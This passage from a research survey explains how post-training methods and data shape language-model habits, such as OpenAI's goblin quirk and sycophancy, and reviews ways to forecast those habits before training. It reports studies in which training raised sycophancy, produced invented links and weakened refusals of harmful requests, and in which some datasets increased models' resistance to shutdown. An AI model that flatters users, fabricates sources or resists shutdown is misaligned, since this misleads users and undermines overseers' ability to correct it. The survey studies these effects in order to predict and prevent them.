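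But memorization doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, report gains from random rewards even without contamination. They argue that random rewards do less damage to a more accurate model because it produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also stresses that a model can be good at a type of task without having seen the test. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

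Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, removed several of these differences. They used two versions of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of main pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when it had begun training on more selective, task-focused data. Each version wrote answers to synthetic arithmetic problems, and both then trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each combination.

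| Version that wrote the answers | Version that trained on them | Accuracy before | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more on average from either set of answers. The number of wrong answers that earned a reward can't explain this, because it was the same for both versions. Memorized test problems can't fully explain it either, because the problems were synthetic. The later version may have been trained on similar ones, though.

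Results also varied widely between runs. With the earlier version's answers, the later version gained only 4.5 points on average, yet one run ended at 80%. A researcher who trained each model once could have concluded either that random rewards have no effect or that they help a great deal. Several of the fingerprint experiments used a single run per setting, so some of their smaller differences may be due to chance.

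Liu and colleagues' finding that the training method mattered more than the base model is compatible with the random-reward experiments, which seem to show the opposite. In the survey experiments, the models mostly entered the final stage without a strong preference for either group, and the data contained a clear signal. Random rewards contain no signal, so any consistent change must come from the model, the prompts or the algorithm.

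### Where OpenAI's goblins came from

OpenAI traced a quirk in a finished product back to its source, which outsiders can rarely do. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users of GPT-5.1 complained in November 2025 that the model was overfamiliar, and the company checked it for verbal tics. The word "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers since the model's launch, and "gremlin" 52% more common. The increase didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when mentions of the creatures multiplied.

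The first clue was that the goblin mentions were concentrated in ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, an option at the time whose system prompt asked for a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of all goblin mentions, so goblins were about 78 times as frequent in them as in other responses. If the model had picked up the habit from internet text, the mentions would have been spread more evenly.

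OpenAI then compared how each reward signal scored answers to the same task from reinforcement learning, with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward for the Nerdy style stood out because it scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't report how much higher the scores were.

This audit implicates one reward signal, but not its format. All the signals scored answers from the same training, so the base model, the prompts and the algorithm can't explain why one signal favored goblin metaphors. OpenAI doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward came from a rubric, ratings or comparisons. Any of these could have favored goblin metaphors if the judge found them charming. A reward in the same format for a formal style would presumably have discouraged such metaphors.

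### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as mentions of goblins became more common with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it.

Zhao and colleagues reproduced this kind of spread in small models. They used SFT to teach Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B four habits, including goblin mentions, each under 15 system prompts. A habit learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while habits learned under some other prompts mostly stayed confined to those prompts. The more a prompt changed the model's internal activations compared with no system prompt, the less the habit tended to spread (average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama).

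To test whether this closeness causes the spread, they first trained a model to respond under a playful prompt as it would without one. They then taught it sycophancy under the playful prompt. The gap between its sycophancy under that prompt and under others shrank from 26.0 points to 5.6. For goblins, the gap shrank only from 61.9 to 51.3. OpenAI's Nerdy prompt still describes a helpful AI mentor, so it may have been close enough to ChatGPT's usual manner for the habit to spread to other prompts, but nobody outside the company can check this.

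The habit of mentioning goblins also passed from one stage of training to the next. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward made words for creatures more common in the model's answers, and some of those answers then became demonstrations for SFT. The next round of training began with a model that already tended to mention goblins.

An invented example shows how quickly such a loop can amplify a habit. Suppose the base policy mentions goblins in 0.1% of its answers, and each round of reward training multiplies the odds of a mention by 2.72 (the effect of a reward gap of 0.5 at a pressure of 2). The rate would never exceed 0.27% if every round started from the original model. But if each round's answers become the demonstrations for the next, the rate reaches 0.74% after two rounds and about 2% after three.

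GPT-5.5 provides some evidence that this happened. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with that model, yet the model mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its SFT data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins, and others with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI doesn't report a training run without the reused answers, so it is unclear how much of the increase they caused.

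OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool Codex. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes it as "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, racoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", with an exception for when the creatures are clearly relevant. OpenAI published its explanation after users noticed the instruction.

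How easily further training can remove a habit depends on the training method. In the survey experiments, a second round of SFT on roughly balanced data removed political preferences of any strength. With DPO, balanced data left the preference largely in place, and reversing an extreme preference required a clear majority of opposing answers in the data. Some models trained with GRPO couldn't return to neutral with any data mixture. Liu and colleagues also used the biased models as teachers, and the students picked up the teachers' preferences from training data that contained no explicit opinion questions.

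## Can a fingerprint be predicted before training?

OpenAI found the reward that led its models to mention goblins by comparing the scores of answers with and without the creatures' names. It could have made a similar comparison before training, but only if somebody had thought to test for those words. Even then, a developer can't predict how common a word will become just from knowing that a reward favors it.

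A developer might want to forecast whether a named habit will grow, by how much, or which unforeseen habits will appear. The size of a change is harder to forecast than its direction because it also depends on how often the base policy shows the habit and how strong the optimization is. Finding an unforeseen habit requires searching the data or the model's answers. A method that does well at one of these forecasts may fail at another.

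### Scoring answers before training

Under weak pressure, the covariance rule reduces to the reward gap, which Shapira and colleagues used to forecast sycophancy. For each message from a mistaken user, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user's view and 64 when instructed to put accuracy first. Public reward models scored all 128 answers.

The gap was positive, favoring agreement, on the 30 to 40% of prompts mentioned earlier. This share was similar across three reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer than when they suggested one.

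To test the forecast, the researchers split the prompts by the sign of the gap. They then drew N answers to each prompt from a different model, without either instruction, and kept the answer with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on the others, as forecast. This was a fairly easy test, because the same reward model was used to make the forecast and to pick the answers. The result mainly shows that a gap measured on one model's instructed answers carries over to another model's ordinary ones.

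Shapira and colleagues also compared a public model before and after PPO, and found it more sycophantic afterwards. Most prompts had a negative gap, so counting signs would have led them to predict a decrease in sycophancy. But they hadn't trained this model themselves, and its training may have used a different reward from the ones they measured.

The same test works for any feature that a program or judge can detect, such as advice to see a doctor:

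1. Draw answers from the base policy on the prompts planned for training, and record the share $p$ that have the feature.
2. If the feature is too rare to measure, write extra answers that have it. Rewriting one answer with and without the feature is safer than giving the model two different instructions, which may also change its tone.
3. Score every answer with the complete reward, including all the signals that training will combine, and subtract each prompt's average.
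4. Compare the average scores with and without the feature to forecast the direction of change.
5. To estimate the size, average $e^{\eta r}$ over the answers with the feature ($m_1$) and without it ($m_0$) at the planned pressure $\eta$. The tilting formula then gives the new share:

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p\, m_1}{p\, m_1 + (1-p)\, m_0}$$

6. Choose the best of 4, 16 and 64 answers, and check whether the feature moves as forecast.

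This procedure works for ratings, rubric scores and answer checks as well as rewards learned from comparisons. Demonstrations have no reward, but a developer can compare how often the feature appears in the demonstrations and in the base policy's answers. For critiques, the developer can compare how often it appears before and after revision.

### When a few answers reverse the forecast

As an earlier example showed, a few high-scoring answers can make a habit spread under strong pressure even though its average gap is negative. They can also suppress a habit whose average gap is positive. Suppose that every sycophantic answer scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5% are excellent and score 4. Corrections average only 0.2, so the gap of +0.8 forecasts more sycophancy. If 30% of the base policy's answers are sycophantic, the formula gives:

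| Optimization pressure | Sycophantic answers |
|---|---|
| 0 (base policy) | 30% |
| 0.5 | 35% |
| 1 | 24% |
| 2 | 2% |

At a pressure of 2, training multiplies the odds of an excellent correction over a sycophantic answer by $e^{2 \times (4-1)}$, or about 400. This more than offsets the rarity of excellent corrections, so sycophancy nearly disappears.

Using exponential averages instead of the plain gap solves this in theory, but a forecast for strong pressure can depend on rare answers that the sample missed. If only one correction in 100 were excellent, a sample of 64 corrections would contain no excellent ones 53% of the time.

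The forecast also applies only to the base policy that supplied the answers. The work on reward bias substitution showed that the same change to a reward can have opposite effects on two models.

### Searching preference data for unnamed habits

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, describe a way to find out what annotators prefer without first listing possible features. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then breaks the difference between the two answers in a pair into recognizable features. It has 32 features for each dataset and uses about four per pair.

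A language model examines five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers keep the description only if it also fits other pairs. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant. The table shows some of the results.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
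|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |

Few people would have thought to look for a preference against sustainability. It probably doesn't reflect the annotators' politics, since 75% of them placed themselves in the center or on the left. Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model could still learn to penalize the topic everywhere, including in answers to users who ask about it.

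Before paying for any labels, a developer can also use the method to check what a model could not learn from a dataset. If the answers being compared never differ in some trait, choices between them cannot reveal a preference about it. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's answers came from one model instructed to express diverse values, and they differ more in content.

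Movva and colleagues tested the refusal finding by changing the data. A reward model trained on Chatbot Arena picked the right answer to only 8.9% of safety questions, where guessing would get 25%. They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature and trained again. The score rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss elsewhere. So the feature identified pairs that taught the reward model to disfavor refusals. The researchers didn't train a chatbot on either version, so the experiment doesn't show how much its refusals would have changed.

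The descriptions are also incomplete. They recovered about two thirds of a black-box reward model's advantage over guessing, and the analysis left out questions with objectively correct answers.

### A forecast checked against a trained model

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, took the step that Movva and colleagues had left out. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the demonstrations in Dolci, the public post-training data for OLMo 3, and used a sparse autoencoder to find features in the model's own activations. They then measured which features were more common in the preferred answers of Dolci's preference pairs, and predicted that DPO on those pairs would strengthen these features.

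Bhalla and colleagues compared the model's answers before and after DPO. For features measured across the whole dataset, the forecasts explained about 90% of the variation in how much different groups of features changed ($R^2 = 0.9$). For features tied to a particular kind of prompt, the forecasts explained 58%. The researchers expected these forecasts to be less accurate because a kind of prompt often made up only about 0.1% of the data.

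The search also found habits that a standard checklist would probably miss. Some pairs favored answers that went along with users' speculative physics theories. Others favored answers that gave links on sensitive topics, supplied questionable fan fiction, or showed knowledge of which benchmark a question came from. All four habits increased after DPO, and almost all the links were invented. The global analysis also found many pairs that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and DPO did make the model refuse fewer harmful requests.

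DPO hardly changed the model's scores on general sycophancy tests, so a developer who had relied on those tests would have missed the change in physics answers.

This is the best evidence that someone can find an unforeseen habit in the data and then see it appear in training. But the researchers measured the feature changes on prompts from Dolci itself. They also presented these habits because they were striking, so the cases don't show how often such predictions are right. Knowing about the habits in advance didn't make them easy to prevent either. Of the four prompt-specific habits, only the invented links became reliably less common when the researchers intervened in training.

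### Forecasts from a model's activations

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced another tool in *Persona Vectors* (2025). As Lambert explains, the method needs only a description of a trait, such as flattery. It collects the model's activations for answers with and without the trait, and takes the difference between the two averages:

$$v = \bar a_{\text{with}} - \bar a_{\text{without}}$$

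Adding this vector to the activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. To turn the vector into a forecast, one can measure how far the training answers $y_i$ lie in its direction compared with the model's own answers $\hat y_i$ to the same prompts $x_i$:

$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(a(x_i, y_i) - a(x_i, \hat y_i)\big) \cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

If the training answers average 1.5 along the flattery vector and the model's own answers average 1.1, the difference of 0.4 predicts more flattery after training. Subtracting the model's own average matters because some prompts, such as a request for comments on a poem, invite praise from any model. The formula doesn't convert 0.4 into a percentage of flattering answers, which requires comparison with earlier training runs.

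This kind of forecast assumes that the vector has the same effect before and after training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports this assumption by showing that vectors from early in OLMo 3 7B's pretraining still steered the finished model's traits. However, that result is about steering and doesn't show how well the vectors forecast what a dataset will teach.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, do without a trait vector. They run the model over the training examples before any fine-tuning and average its activations at the last token of each example. They then add this average $h$, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to the activations $a$ while the model answers test questions:

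$$\tilde a = a + \alpha h$$

If the model now names the panda as its favorite animal more often, the researchers predict that training on the data would have a similar effect. They tested this on datasets that gave a model a preference without mentioning that preference, as in subliminal learning. Keyword searches and GPT-4o found nothing suspicious in the datasets. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target.

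| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for the panda and the United Kingdom came close. The forecast for Reagan correctly predicted a rise, but of only 13 points, when the preference rose by 89. The forecast for New York got the direction wrong. Training on ordinary control data also cut the preference for New York, to 0.8%, so fine-tuning itself seems to have displaced the model's usual answer. Adding an average of the data to the model's old activations can't reproduce that effect.

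Even the successful forecasts look better than they would have in practice, because Wang and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. A real forecaster would have to choose $\alpha$ without knowing the outcome, and the forecast depends heavily on that choice. In a test with four training examples, the Reagan forecast was 15.6% at a strength of 1, 17.6% at 2 and zero at 3, where the model's text had become nonsense.

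The safety results show a similar gap between direction and size. Before training, Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 40.75% of attack prompts.

| Training data | Forecast rise (points) | Actual rise (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions without safety topics | 11.4 | 4.1 |
| Instructions with safety topics | 6.5 | 1.1 |
| Secure code | 4.3 | 7.1 |
| Insecure code | 4.1 | 4.7 |

All four forecasts got the direction right, but always predicting a rise would have done the same. The forecasts also ranked both instruction datasets above both code datasets, although the code datasets did more harm. The method's main attraction is that it takes less computing time than fine-tuning. Forecasting the panda preference took 449 seconds on one processor, compared with 2,519 for the fine-tuning.

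### Asking a language model to read the data

Researchers can also have a language model read the training examples and predict their effect. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of more than 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 sets of demonstrations and 16 kinds of failure, including sycophancy and deception. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given set of demonstrations will clearly increase a given kind of failure.

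They scored the forecasts by AUROC, the chance that a case where the failure grew received a higher forecast than a case where it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. Leading language models, asked directly, scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models that forecast how training would change their own behavior did no better, scoring 0.448.

Chen and colleagues did better by splitting up the task. A language model inspects the dataset and writes a report on any corrupting patterns. A second step uses this report to score how strongly the data pushes toward each failure. A simple regression then combines four numbers: the score for the failure in question, the highest score for any failure, how often that failure grew in earlier training runs, and how often the model already shows it. This forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.801 on held-out datasets and models, including the five strongest models in the study.

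The forecaster's probabilities were also somewhat more accurate than a constant forecast. The failure grew in about 22% of the test cases, so always forecasting 22% would give a Brier score of 0.172 (lower is better). The forecaster scored 0.134.

Of the two scores taken from the data, the regression relied almost entirely on the highest score for any failure, which is the same for every failure in a dataset. Two failures therefore receive different forecasts from the same data mostly because one of them grows more often in general. The system seems better at recognizing data that will corrupt a model than at predicting which habit the data will leave. Its outcomes also come from multiple-choice questions. Using it to remove suspicious examples often improved the answers to those questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

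### Which side effect will appear?

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, tested whether someone reading a training dataset can name its side effect. They used automated search to produce 6,575 small sets of demonstrations that look fairly ordinary but change one of eight behaviors, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. One set contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a model fine-tuned on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

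Machine learning researchers read some of these datasets and chose from the eight behaviors. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same.

| Counted as correct | Guessing | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behavior that the dataset induces | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the behavior that the search had targeted | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

The first row overstates how good the forecasts were. Many datasets changed several behaviors, and 67% of all datasets in the study increased resistance to shutdown. Someone who predicted that effect every time would have scored about 67%, higher than the researchers did. When GPT-5.6 Sol missed the targeted behavior, it usually predicted increased resistance to shutdown too. The second row better measures whether a reader can identify a particular effect, although it counts some true predictions as mistakes. The language model scored well above the people on both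 measures.

Choosing from a menu of eight behaviors is also easier than the task would be in practice, so Ye and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to list four possible side effects of each dataset without a menu. For 19% of the datasets, none of its guesses matched the targeted behavior. That is a fairly good result, given that the search had favored datasets whose effects were hard to foresee. But a developer with four guesses per dataset would still have to find out which were true.

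Side effects often depend on the data rather than on one particular model, which is encouraging for forecasters. Ye and colleagues found their datasets by training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 72% of the datasets had the same side effect in all five other models tested. Among datasets whose side effects three language models had all failed to predict, 53% had the same effect in all five. Some effects didn't reappear even when the researchers trained on the same data again, so no method could have forecast them reliably.

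### Has anyone forecast the effect of the format?

A method that can predict a habit can't necessarily predict a fingerprint, which is what the format itself contributes. To show that it can, researchers would have to change the format while keeping the content fixed, and none of these experiments did.

| Forecast | Training signal | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward gap (Shapira and colleagues) | Rewards learned from comparisons | Best-of-N selection |
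| Features of answer pairs (Movva and colleagues) | Comparisons | Retrained reward models |
| Features of the model's activations (Bhalla and colleagues) | Comparisons | Model trained with DPO |
| Averaged activations (Wang and colleagues) | Demonstrations and other text | Fine-tuned models |
| Scores from reading the data (Chen and colleagues) | Demonstrations | Fine-tuned models |
| Guesses from reading the data (Ye and colleagues) | Demonstrations | Fine-tuned models |

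*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a change of format. The researchers used preference pairs, demonstrations or documents to train small models to have three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. Some of the demonstrations were the preferred answers from pairs. But the researchers adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often in every version, so the results can't be used to compare how strongly the formats teach it.

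Instead, they measured how easily interpretability tools could detect the quirks in the models. The results varied greatly with the training method, and neither pairs nor demonstrations consistently made a quirk easier to find. A forecasting method based on activations may therefore work for models trained on demonstrations but not for models trained on comparisons.

The experiment described earlier, with shared answers and judges, could provide the missing test. Before training, a forecaster would see the data in one format and record how it expects each habit to change. Its forecasts would have to beat a simple baseline that predicts the same change in every format.

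The theory's predictions for different formats differ enough to test. Suppose that 30% of the base policy's medical answers advise the user to see a doctor. The judges include this advice in 60% of the demonstrations they write. When they compare an answer that has the advice with one that doesn't, they prefer the one with it 57% of the time. Answers with the advice are correct as often as answers without it. Ideal fine-tuning on the demonstrations would raise the share of answers with the advice to 60%. Training on the comparisons at a pressure of 5 would raise it to 64%, and training on an answer check would leave it at 30%.
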